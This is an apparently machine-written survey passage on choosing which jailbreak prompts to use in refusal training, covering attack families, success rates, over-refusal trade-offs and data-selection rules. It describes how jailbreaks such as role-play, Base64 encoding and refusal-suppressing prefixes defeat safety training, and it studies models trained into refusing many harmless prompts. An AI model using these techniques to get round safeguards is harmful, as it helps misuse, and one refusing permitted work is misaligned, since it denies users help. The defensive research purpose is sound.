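# Choosing which adversarial examples to train on for the broadest refusal robustness

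## Adversarial training for refusals and the problem of which examples to use

For a chat assistant, adversarial training means training the language model to respond safely to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Users trade jailbreaks online, researchers gather them into datasets, and automated systems write them by the thousand, so a developer usually has far more than it makes sense to train on.

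The choice of training examples matters mostly because of attacks that are not in the collection. A model can learn to refuse every jailbreak it trained on and still answer the same harmful request when it is disguised in a way nobody thought to include. Researchers have tried choosing the prompts on which a model fails most often, choosing those on which its behaviour is least predictable, choosing for variety, and ordering the prompts from easy to hard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) places refusal training alongside monitoring and access restrictions as defences against misuse, so another defence may still stop a jailbreak that gets past the model.

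### How a chat model learns to refuse

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana et al., 2024) divides language model training into three stages. Pretraining on a very large body of text gives the model its capabilities. Instruction fine-tuning then teaches it to do what a user asks. At this point the model will attempt any task it can do, including harmful ones, so developers add safety fine-tuning, which trains it to favour outputs that people consider safe.

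The simplest kind of safety fine-tuning is imitation. A developer pairs harmful requests with refusals, mixes those pairs with ordinary requests and helpful answers, and adjusts the model so that each target answer becomes more probable. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the training loss as a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful } x} \ell(x, y_{\text{refusal}}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless } x} \ell(x, y_{\text{answer}})$$

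Here $\ell$ is the negative log-probability that the model assigns to the target answer, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on safety. A larger $\alpha$ may make the model less useful. Other methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, train on comparisons between better and worse answers instead of a single target, but they also need prompts.

Models learn fairly easily to respond safely to plain harmful requests. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a training mix with about 5% refusal pairs is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of these requests.

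Disguised requests are harder. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes an attacker who starts from a prompt P that the model refuses and submits a modified prompt P′ in the hope of an on-topic answer to P. The modified prompt presents the same harmful request in a different form. Jailbreaks that share a technique form a family, such as role-play, encoded text, optimised suffixes (strings that a search program tunes until the model complies), or gradual steering over many turns of conversation.

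Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first plainly and then inside eleven known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. For requests about violent crime, where the models had been safest without jailbreaks, it rose from 1.56% to 16.67%.

Developers respond by putting jailbreaks into the safety data. The loop runs roughly like this:

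1. Collect or generate jailbreaks and try them on the target model, the one to be made more robust.
2. Have people or classifier models judge which answers are harmful.
3. Pair the jailbreaks that work with safe answers.
4. Fine-tune the target model on these pairs, usually with harmless prompts mixed in.
5. Attack the new model and repeat.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) describes one pass through these steps with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 existing jailbreaks and had three classifiers vote on whether each answer was harmful. A prompt's harmful rate is the share of its answers voted harmful. The rate was zero for 2,607 prompts, so there was no failure to correct. Five prompts produced only harmful answers, which left no safe answer to copy. The other 2,388 produced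 both harmful and safe answers, and the researchers used the model's own safe answers as training targets.

Theoretical work describes the same loop as a min-max problem. An inner search looks for the change to the input that raises the model's loss the most, and an outer step adjusts the model to lower that worst-case loss. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a developer wants to lower the worst-case loss over everything users might write, but can only lower it over a finite dataset. They argue that researchers have focused mostly on the inner search and neglected the gap between the dataset and the rest of language.

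### Two causes of jailbreaks

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and later work still leans on both.

Wei and colleagues call one way that safety training fails "competing objectives". Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a prompt might ask the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model complies. A refusal is then a very unlikely continuation, so the model gives the harmful answer. On a set of 32 harmful requests, this technique worked 22% of the time against GPT-4, but only 6% of the time when Wei and colleagues replaced the opening with a neutral greeting. A related technique, which tells the model not to use the usual wording of refusals, worked on 25% of requests. Inverting its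 instructions reduced that to zero.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining data is much larger and more varied than safety data, so a model gains abilities that safety training doesn't cover. GPT-4 had learned Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, and an attack using it succeeded on 34% of the requests, compared with 3% for the same requests in plain text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, was less vulnerable because it mostly failed to decode the text, and 91% of its replies were neither a refusal nor a relevant answer.

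Jain and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside small models that they trained on an artificial language. Controlling the language let them leave an instruction out of safety training while including another that did the same job. Jailbreaks produced internal activations close to those of safe inputs, so the change that safety training had made to the network had little effect on them. The researchers ran matching experiments on Llama models where they could. Even so, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the exact reasons for failure as poorly understood, which seems fair.

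If the mismatched generalisation hypothesis is even partly right, it explains why unseen families of attack are hard to defend against. Training on more role-play prompts may well make a model better at refusing harmful role-play, but there is no obvious reason it would help the model refuse harmful requests in encoded text. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, is the clearest early case. Anthropic had not published its training data, but Wei and colleagues found indirect evidence that it had trained the model to refuse harmful role-play. One popular role-play jailbreak worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 but on none with Claude. A combined attack that used encoding still worked on 84% of the requests with Claude, and for every request at least one of the attacks they tried succeeded.

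Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone will not close the gap between a model's abilities and its safety training, because safety training may not cover the new abilities a larger model gains. Refusals do sometimes carry over to attacks that were not in the training data. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% when it trained on three kinds of harmful prompt. How far refusal spreads beyond the training examples should therefore be measured for each method.

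### Choosing k prompts out of N

Much of the literature on safety training concerns the training objective. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) adds that the refusal policy a model learns also depends on which examples are selected for training.

Call the candidate pool $P$. It holds all $N$ adversarial prompts available. The developer can afford to train on $k$ of them, picks a subset $S$ of that size, and gets a model $\theta_S$. Let $U$ be a set of attacks from families absent from training and $B$ a set of harmless prompts. The selection problem is then

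$$\min_{S \subseteq P,\; |S| = k} \mathrm{ASR}_U(\theta_S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{ORR}_B(\theta_S) \le \tau$$

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that a judge marks as producing a harmful answer. The over-refusal rate (ORR) is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, and $\tau$ is the highest ORR the developer will accept.

One reason not to train on every available example is the computation required. To score 5,000 prompts, Gupta and colleagues sampled 320,000 answers per model, each with three verdicts, before any training began. Pools also contain many near-duplicates. Finally, *RISA* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that a small number of safety examples makes a model safer, but too many make it refuse safe prompts.

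Trying every subset is infeasible. Choosing half of Gupta and colleagues' 2,388 usable prompts allows more than $10^{700}$ different training sets, and testing each one takes a training run. The more basic difficulty is that the developer wants to minimise the success of attack families they do not have, so they cannot use that success rate directly to choose examples. Every selection rule instead uses a measurable substitute, such as how often the model fails on a prompt or how similar one prompt is to another, and works only if the substitute predicts robustness to attacks from outside the pool. The best a researcher can do is hold out a known family, select and train without it, and then test on it.

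### Why over-refusal belongs beside attack success

A model that refuses every prompt has an ASR of zero. As Maple and colleagues write, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe." Adversarial training pushes models towards this extreme, because refusing anything that *looks* like a jailbreak is an easy way to fit the training data.

Gupta and colleagues found that training on jailbreaks can make a model refuse many more harmless prompts. After the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the hardest half of the usable prompts, ASR on new jailbreaks from the same collection fell from 11.5% to 2.1%. But refusal of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks rose from 22.4% to 83.8%, and refusal of ordinary harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32.0%. A control model trained on the same number of harmless prompts refused 32.4% of the jailbreak-styled ones, so fine-tuning alone explains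 only a small part of the rise. Claude v1.3 may have had a milder form of the same problem, since it refused a harmless control prompt that Wei and colleagues put inside the role-play attacks.

Researchers measure over-refusal with test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench, which consist largely of safe prompts that look risky on the surface (reviewed in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, 2025). *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) combines the attack success rate (ASR) and the over-refusal rate (ORR) into one score, the harmonic mean of (1 − ASR) and (1 − ORR), and a model that refuses everything scores zero. For the Llama model above, with the jailbreak-styled prompts as the harmless set, adversarial training lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.28. The conclusion that training made the model worse overall depends on giving a wrongly refused question about the same weight as a successful attack,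 and a developer worried about weapons might reasonably disagree with that weighting. A fixed limit on over-refusal lets the developer choose the weighting but requires them to state it.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows that ASR depends on whether success means any non-refusal or only harmful help that is useful, and that the ranking of two attacks can reverse when each gets a different number of attempts. Automated judges also make mistakes; the one Maple and colleagues chose flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. Figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, and a gap of two or three percentage points between selection rules means little unless the same judge scored both under the same conditions.

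### How far the test lies from the training

A low ASR also means different things depending on which attacks produced it. Three distances between test and training are worth keeping apart.

Held-out prompts are new prompts that use a technique from training. The 2.1% above was measured on held-out prompts, because the training and test prompts were different but both came from WildJailbreak, a large public collection.

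An unseen variant is an altered form of a technique the model was trained on. For a model trained on present-tense role-play, the same role-play in the past tense would be an unseen variant. Hu and colleagues describe models that can refuse an elaborate optimised attack but answer when someone puts the request into the past tense or translates it.

An attack family is unseen if its technique is absent from the training data. Encoded text was probably unseen for Claude v1.3 after its role-play training, though nobody outside Anthropic can be certain without that data.

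Whether a jailbreak counts as a variant or a new family depends on the taxonomy. The one that Maple and colleagues use has four families, which split into eight categories and then seventeen mechanisms, and holding out a single mechanism is a much easier test than holding out a whole family. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) describes an experiment that removed one type of jailbreak at a time from a classifier's training data and tested the classifier on the missing type. Scores were nearly perfect for some types, partly because similar ones had stayed in the training set. Holding out a family is therefore a weaker test of generalization when the training data still contains a similar family.

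### A toy example

Suppose the pool holds six prompts from three families and the budget is three. Each selection rule picks as follows.

| Prompt | Family | Harmful rate | Hardest-first | Uncertainty sampling | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | role-play | 0.90 | yes | | yes |
| B | role-play | 0.80 | yes | yes | |
| C | role-play | 0.50 | yes | yes | |
| D | encoding | 0.45 | | yes | yes |
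| E | encoding | 0.10 | | | |
| F | multi-turn | 0.05 | | | yes |

Hardest-first selects the three prompts with the highest harmful rates, all of which are role-play. Uncertainty sampling selects the prompts whose outcomes are hardest to predict, which are those with rates closest to 50%. C succeeds half the time, D is close to that, and B is next closest. A, which succeeds 90% of the time, is as predictable as E, which succeeds 10% of the time. The diversity rule selects one prompt per family, here the hardest in each. A curriculum, meaning a planned order of training examples, uses all six from F up to A. That is twice the budget, so a fair comparison would need to give the other rules the same amount of training or apply the curriculum to a chosen three.

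The best choice depends on how well training on one prompt generalizes to others. Before training, the average harmful rate over the six prompts is 0.47. If training reduces the harmful rate to zero only on the exact prompts in the training set, hardest-first does best, with an average of 0.10, against about 0.18 for uncertainty sampling and 0.23 for diversity. If training on one prompt reduces the rate to zero for its whole family, the ranking reverses, with diversity at zero, uncertainty sampling just under 0.01, and hardest-first still at 0.10.

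Real training presumably falls somewhere between these extremes. Prompt F rarely works, but it is the only multi-turn prompt in the pool and may not be typical of multi-turn attacks. Hardest-first also leaves the encoding and multi-turn families out of training, while the diverse set includes them, so testing on those families would not compare the two models on equal terms. A fair test needs a family that none of the rules could have picked, such as optimised suffixes, and the six harmful rates do not show which rule would do best there.

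## Training on the prompts a model fails most often

Hardest-first selection did best in one version of the toy example and worst in the other, and only real training runs can show which version is more realistic. Gupta and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They compared training each model on the jailbreaks it failed most often with training it on a random half of the same pool, using the same target answer for each prompt in both cases.

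### Measuring how often a model fails

The harmful rate comes from the 64 sampled answers per prompt and the three-classifier vote described earlier. Both models answered the same 5,000 WildJailbreak prompts at temperature 1, which means sampling from the model's own unmodified probabilities. The classifiers were WildGuard, MD-Judge and Llama-Guard-3. WildJailbreak prompts are mostly long role-play scenarios, on which each classifier makes its own odd mistakes, and a majority vote dampens these. For a prompt $x$ with sampled answers $y_1, \dots, y_{64}$, the harmful rate is

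$$p(x) = \frac{1}{64}\,\#\{\,i : \text{at least two judges label } y_i \text{ harmful}\,\}$$

The researchers kept a prompt only if $0 < p(x) < 1$, so that each one had both a failure to correct and a safe answer to copy. For the 3B model, this rule removed 2,504 prompts that never caused a failure and 8 that always did, leaving 2,488. For the 8B model, it left 2,388.

The lower boundary is somewhat imprecise. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time has roughly an even chance of failing on all 64 tries, so some of the discarded prompts do work occasionally. Many of the remaining prompts also rarely work. The table gives the number of usable prompts in each band of harmful rate, along with the variance $p(1-p)$, which matters later.

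| Harmful rate $p$ | Variance $p(1-p)$ | Prompts, 8B | Prompts, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | up to 0.16 | 115 | 116 |
| 60–80% | 0.16–0.24 | 124 | 174 |
| 40–60% | 0.24–0.25 | 197 | 267 |
| 20–40% | 0.16–0.24 | 370 | 406 |
| 10–20% | 0.09–0.16 | 339 | 360 |
| 5–10% | 0.05–0.09 | 502 | 465 |
| under 5% | under 0.05 | 741 | 700 |

### Five training sets

Gupta and colleagues built five training sets for each model:

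- **Hard** contains the usable jailbreaks, sorted from the highest harmful rate to the lowest.
- **Random** contains the same jailbreaks in random order.
- **Control** contains an equal number of ordinary harmless prompts.
- **Hard-Mixed** alternates the Hard sequence with harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks.
- **Random-Mixed** alternates the Random sequence with those same harmless prompts.

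The researchers went through each training set once, in order, and evaluated the model at the halfway point. By then, the 8B model in the Hard run had trained on the 1,194 hardest prompts, and the one in the Random run had trained on a random 1,194. About half of the hardest prompts were also in the random half. Based on the midpoints of the bands above, the average harmful rate was roughly 0.38 in the hard half and 0.21 in the random half.

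For each jailbreak, the researchers picked one of the model's own safe answers at random and used it as the target in every set. Otherwise, a difference between Hard and Random might come from the answers rather than the prompts. To get targets for the jailbreak-styled harmless prompts, they sampled four answers to each of 3,000 prompts and kept the prompts the model complied with at least once. They trained with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

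### What choosing the hardest half changed

These are the results on WildJailbreak's test prompts. Over-refusal here means refusal of jailbreak-styled harmless prompts.

| Model | ASR, 8B | Over-refusal, 8B | ASR, 3B | Over-refusal, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
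| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

When the training set contains only jailbreaks, selection hardly matters. The hard half is one point better on the 8B model and 0.2 points worse on the 3B model. Training on either half brings ASR close to zero, so there is little room for a difference. Based on the over-refusal columns, the models seem to have mostly learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, which they can learn about as well from easy prompts as from hard ones.

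The harmless prompts in the mixed sets look the same but get helpful answers, so the rule no longer fits, and the model has to learn something about what the prompt asks for. Compared with the random half, the hard half of these sets cuts ASR by 2.8 points on the 8B model and 3.4 points on the 3B model. It also raises refusals of harmless prompts by 19.0 and 13.8 points.

The WildJailbreak test set has 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). So about 100 attacks succeeded against the 8B model after training on Hard-Mixed, compared with about 160 after Random-Mixed. The model wrongly refused 103 harmless prompts after Hard-Mixed and 63 after Random-Mixed. Chance in the selection of test prompts would rarely produce differences this large. Chance in training could also have contributed, though, and Gupta and colleagues list only one random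 seed.

Results on two other sources of test prompts are similar but weaker. On harmful jailbreaks from WildGuardMix, a related public collection, ASR is 2.9% for Hard-Mixed and 4.4% for Random-Mixed on the 8B model, and 1.8% and 3.8% on the 3B model. The original 8B model started at 3.2%, so Hard-Mixed lowered its ASR by only 0.3 points and Random-Mixed raised it by 1.2. This contradicts Gupta and colleagues' claim that mixed training leaves all the safety benchmarks well below the original model. On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, both methods are at about zero on the 8B model, so the results don't show which is better.

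Training the 3B model only on ordinary harmless prompts (the Control condition) lowered its WildJailbreak ASR from 20.1% to 11.8%, so much of the improvement on that model may have little to do with jailbreaks. On the 8B model, the same training raised ASR on ClearHarm from 1.1% to 6.8%.

### How much of the gain survives at equal over-refusal

Gupta and colleagues conclude that choosing hard prompts shifts the balance towards safety and isn't a straightforward improvement. They suggest that the model learns finer distinctions from the random half because that half includes easier-looking jailbreaks. Hard prompts may instead just make the model more likely to refuse, in which case a developer could get much the same effect by using fewer harmless prompts.

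Their figures allow a rough comparison of the models at equal over-refusal. If a developer randomly sent 39% of prompts to the 8B model trained on Random and the rest to the one trained on Random-Mixed, the pair would refuse 49.0% of the jailbreak-styled harmless prompts, the same share as the Hard-Mixed model. The pair's ASR would be about 6.0%, compared with 5.1% for the Hard-Mixed model, so the advantage of hard prompts shrinks from 2.8 points to 0.9. For the 3B model, it shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.3. On the WildGuardMix test sets, the same calculation leaves an advantage of 0.3 points for the 8B model and 0.2 for the 3B.

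Gaps that small could be noise, and a coin toss between two models is a crude baseline that a properly tuned mix might well beat. The result suggests that most of the apparent gain came from moving along the trade-off between ASR and over-refusal, though I would not read it as proof that hardness is useless. Gupta and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would be to train on random jailbreaks with several shares of harmless prompts and compare models that refuse equally often.

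If over-refusal matters as much as resistance to attacks, training on the hard half does worse than random selection. On the 8B model, the harmonic-mean score used earlier is 0.66 for Hard-Mixed and 0.80 for Random-Mixed. On the 3B model, the scores are 0.50 and 0.63. Both original models score 0.83.

Better harmless prompts might reduce some of the over-refusal. Gupta and colleagues chose theirs at random from those the model would sometimes answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) instead selects harmless prompts whose internal representations are close to the model's boundary between answering and refusing. Preference training on these reduced over-refusal more than training on random prompts from the same pool, on both test sets. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* reports that 248 harmless examples built around the phrases that trigger refusals worked better than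 roughly 22,000 generic ones. Nobody seems to have combined this kind of selection with training on the hardest half of jailbreaks.

### Hardness and uncertainty are nearly the same here

Treat each answer to a prompt as a coin toss that comes up harmful with probability $p$. Coding harmful as 1 and safe as 0, the variance of the outcome is

$$\mathrm{Var} = p(1-p)$$

The variance of a jailbreak's outcome, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its success rate, is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls symmetrically to zero at 0 and 1. A jailbreak with a success rate of 0.9 has variance 0.090 and one with a rate of 0.094 has variance 0.085, so their outcomes are about equally uncertain, even though the first is nearly ten times as likely to succeed.

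In this pool, uncertainty sampling would pick mostly the same prompts as hardest-first selection, although the two methods could differ widely in other pools. The hardest half on the 8B model consists of the prompts with rates of about 0.094 or more. Every prompt between 0.094 and 0.906 has a variance of at least 0.085, which also puts it in the most uncertain half. The two halves can differ only because of prompts with rates above 0.906, which are hard but fairly predictable. Those all fall in the top band of the table, which holds 115 prompts, so at most 115 of the 1,194 prompts (under 10%) would change, and the true number is presumably smaller. On the 3B model, the limit is 116 of 1,244.

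The experiment thus nearly tests uncertainty sampling too, at least when uncertainty means variance in the outcome, because most jailbreaks in the pool rarely succeed against these two models. Against a model with weak safety training, many prompts would have success rates near 1, and the two rules would choose quite different sets. The training order would also differ, since the Hard set began with the most reliable jailbreaks and uncertainty sampling would begin with those that succeed about 50% of the time.

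### Limits of the experiment

Order is also a problem for the comparison with Random. Gupta and colleagues attribute any difference to which half of the pool each model was trained on, but only the Hard sets were ordered from hardest to easiest. After a short warm-up, the learning rate fell during training, so most of the hardest prompts also got larger updates than the easier ones. Training on the hardest half in shuffled order would separate the effect of selection from that of order.

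Both models belong to the Llama 3 family. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the halfway point after looking at the distribution of harmful rates. Their reason for stopping there is sensible enough, since 76% of the 8B model's easier 1,194 prompts had succeeded at most 3 times in 64. But we can't tell from one cutoff whether training on the hardest tenth would work better than training on the hardest half, or whether the easier half would have worked nearly as well.

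The three classifiers that scored the pool also approved the target answers and judged the model's answers on the test. If all three miss the same kind of harmful answer, such as one wrapped in fiction, the model could learn to give such answers and the test would not detect it.

The results are limited as evidence of robustness to unseen jailbreak families, mainly because the tests are close to the training data. The WildJailbreak test uses held-out prompts from the same collection. WildGuardMix comes from an overlapping group of researchers and contains similar adversarial prompts, while ClearHarm consists of plainly harmful requests. No test holds out a jailbreak family or targets encoded text, optimised suffixes or multi-turn steering. A model trained on the hard half might do better on those attacks, or it might do worse if the prompts in that half mostly use a few techniques, as in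 the toy example.

A prompt's harmful rate on one model may not hold for another, even one trained on the same data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained 150 small models from 75 pretraining runs, gave them all the same safety training, and sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreaks. Per-prompt rates of non-refusal correlated at 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run and at 0.811 between models from separate runs on the same data. The most effective of 91 attack templates against one model was also the most effective against a model from a second run in only 27% of pairs.

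Hardness scores still carry over fairly well on average. Chang and colleagues took the tenth of the prompts that broke one model most often and tried them on another model pretrained separately on the same data. The second model broke only about 7% less often. A developer who borrowed scores from a similar model would probably get a decent list of hard prompts, but with many of them ranked wrongly. All these models had only about a billion parameters, and non-refusal is a looser measure than harmfulness, so the figures may not transfer to larger chat models.

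### Pass-rate filtering in reinforcement learning

Filtering out prompts with a harmful rate of zero is optional in supervised fine-tuning, because those prompts have safe target answers and training on them would still change the model a little. Filtering is nearly necessary in some forms of reinforcement learning.

The usual method in recent safety work is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, a judge gives each a reward $r_i$, and training makes an answer more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of its group:

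$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For example, four answers might each get a reward of 1 if safe and 0 if harmful. If three are safe, each safe answer gets an advantage $A_i$ of about 0.58 and the harmful one gets −1.73, so the model moves away from the harmful answer. If all four are safe, or all four are harmful, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

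If a model answers a prompt harmfully with probability $p$, the chance that $G$ answers include both harmful and harmless ones is $1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$. With four answers, this is 88% at a harmful rate of 0.5 but only 33% at 0.094. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025), which is about reasoning problems rather than jailbreaks, calls $p(1-p)$ the "learnability" of a question and favours questions that score high on it. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound, also proportional to $p(1-p)$, on how far training can move the model on a given prompt. The argument against using prompts with a rate of exactly 0 or 1 is solid, but the argument for preferring 0.5 to 0.2 is weaker, and *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* notes that an earlier proof in its favour relies on strong assumptions.

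Safety researchers have adopted the filter, mostly without testing it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove the zero-gradient result in *DeShortcut-Align* and drop every prompt on which a model always succeeds or always fails. They then train 4-billion and 7-billion-parameter models on just 400 harmful and 220 harmless prompts, but don't compare the results with training on an unfiltered set.

In a larger case, the Qwen3Guard report sampled eight answers from Qwen3-4B to each harmful prompt in WildJailbreak's training data, with and without jailbreak disguises, and removed prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. That left 6,700 prompts for the model's ordinary mode and 13,700 for its reasoning mode. A jailbreak that works 5% of the time has about a two-thirds chance of producing eight safe answers, so this filter discards many weak jailbreaks that Gupta and colleagues would have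 kept.

In the Qwen3Guard results, changing the reward affected refusals far more than choosing hard prompts did in the Llama experiments. In ordinary mode, rewarding only safety gave 100% safe answers by WildGuard's judgement but raised the refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6%. On the same filtered prompts, a second reward that also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals gave 98.1% safe answers and a refusal rate of 5.3%, about 90 points lower than with the safety-only reward. A stricter judge put the second model's safety at 86.5%, so some of that success depends on the judge. The test prompts were again held-out prompts from WildJailbreak.

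*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone quickly reached its maximum reward, and the model's answers became much shorter. Adding harmless prompts with their own reward for helpfulness gave a better balance between safety and refusal.

#### Prompts on which the model always fails

Filtering by pass rate also removes the jailbreaks that work every time, which are arguably the ones a developer most wants to fix. Gupta and colleagues lost almost nothing this way because they had only a handful of such prompts, but the loss matters more when the model is weaker. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that many prompts produced groups in which every answer was unsafe. On difficult prompts, the rate of unsafe answers stayed high during training, and the unsafe answers became more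 varied. Among other changes, the paper proposes giving the model a safe reference answer when a group provides no training signal.

*CHASE* (2026) uses a similar remedy. GRPO alone raised the refusal rate on a set of adversarially rewritten prompts from 0% to 48%, even though most groups carried little signal. The researchers then sampled many answers from the partly trained model and fine-tuned it on its best refusals. For prompts the model never refused, they had another model write the refusal. Gupta and colleagues propose a similar method for the jailbreaks they dropped because they always succeeded. The target model would reword the other model's answer to keep it close to its own style.

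### Other comparisons with random choice

Very few safety studies compare filtered prompts with a random set of the same size. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It scores each prompt by the average reward of the model's answers, discards the easy prompts, and samples the rest around a target difficulty suited to the model's size. Training converged on the selected data but not on randomly sampled data.

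The evidence for selection here is limited to a single plot of total reward, with no ASR for the model trained on random data. Sun and colleagues also applied the filter to a pool of mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems alongside the harmful prompts, so the failure to converge might have come from unsuitable reasoning problems. Their difficulty score combines four rewards, including one for giving useful advice, so it differs from the harmful rate. The final model did well on WildJailbreak and on two kinds of automatically rewritten attack, but without a matching test of the randomly trained model, these results don't show whether the filter helped.

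*ARES* (2026) reports safety scores for models repaired using attacks from its red-teaming system, which samples them either uniformly or by adapting to find more effective ones. Compared with uniform sampling, adaptive sampling raised the safety score from 0.91 to 0.97 on StrongREJECT and from 0.88 to 0.95 on HarmBench, two public benchmarks, with no change in general knowledge. These gains are larger than those Gupta and colleagues found, but the comparison leaves out over-refusal, which rose when they chose harder prompts. The scores also don't separate familiar attack techniques from new ones.

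In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), Yin, Leong and colleagues select from 40,000 WildJailbreak training examples for two reasoning models. One of their filters keeps the 5,600 examples that a judge model flags as unsafe, a crude form of pass-rate filtering. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples cut its attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 19.0% to 6.5%, while training on the full set cut it to 2.0%. Their own method reached 6.0% with 700 examples, chosen because the model's internal inclination to refuse collapses just before it answers. Without a run on 700 random examples, it's hard to say whether the selection method produced this result or whether almost any 700 would have. The test attacks also came from the same collection as the training data.

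*DE-Venus* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on selected data stayed within 0.5% of the full-data result on WildJailbreak. The selection removed some of the mathematics and instruction-following prompts from the training mixture, so the result has little bearing on which jailbreaks to train on.

*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tests five difficulty scores for choosing fine-tuning data on tasks outside safety, such as commonsense question answering. Random sampling was consistently competitive and often the best. Most methods stopped improving by half the data, which suggests that much of it was redundant. Refusing jailbreaks may be different, because a safety-trained model already handles most of the pool, so much of a random sample goes to prompts it rarely fails. However, Gupta and colleagues removed the prompts with no observed failures before drawing their random half, so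 their comparison leaves out the most obvious benefit of filtering.

Only one of these studies deliberately tests whether training on a model's failures helps against unfamiliar attacks. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) applies preference training only to requests the target model had answered unsafely, then tests the model on topics and attack styles absent from training. The attack success rate fell by 10 to 30 points, and for all but one model most of the gain came from the first 2,000 examples. Training on a model's failures can therefore improve its resistance to attack styles it hasn't seen. The study has no comparison set of randomly chosen attacks, so whether training on failures works better than training on a random selection remains untested.

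## Asking for labels where a model is least certain

Ranking jailbreaks by harmful rate means sampling and judging many answers to every prompt in the pool. Active learning tries to avoid this work by choosing in advance which examples are worth labelling. A developer trains a model on a small labelled set, uses it to score a large unlabelled pool, and sends the examples with the least certain predictions to people or another judge for labelling. The developer then adds the newly labelled examples to the training set, retrains the model, and repeats the process.

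The method makes most sense when the examples that matter are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier to flag harmful text. Only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved hateful threats. Someone who labelled 2,000 random prompts would expect to find fewer than one of each, and would spend nearly all their time on harmless prompts.

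### Entropy and margin

*Less is more* (2021) lists three popular ways to score uncertainty. Least confidence uses only the probability of the most likely label. The margin is the gap between the two most likely labels, so a small margin means high uncertainty. Entropy uses the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose a classifier sorts prompts into safe, fraud and violence.

| Prompt | Safe | Fraud | Violence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
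|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.12 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

Margin sampling would choose A for labeling first, because the classifier gives its top two labels nearly equal probability. Entropy sampling would choose B first, because its probability is more spread out across the labels. Least confidence ranks them equally.

With only two labels, such as safe and harmful, all three scores give the same ranking, with probabilities nearest 0.5 at the top. The variance of the harmful rate, $p(1-p)$, also ranks values of $p$ nearest 0.5 highest, but there $p$ is measured from failures that actually happened rather than estimated by a classifier, whose estimate can be badly wrong.

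### OpenAI's moderation classifier

Markov and colleagues wanted training data from OpenAI's real traffic, since classifiers trained on public datasets did poorly on it. In each round they scored a large random sample of traffic with the current classifier and chose texts to label in three ways. They took some at random, to keep part of the data representative. They took others at random from the texts that scored above a threshold for some category of harm. The rest were the texts with scores closest to 0.5. They then reweighted the selection to make it more varied.

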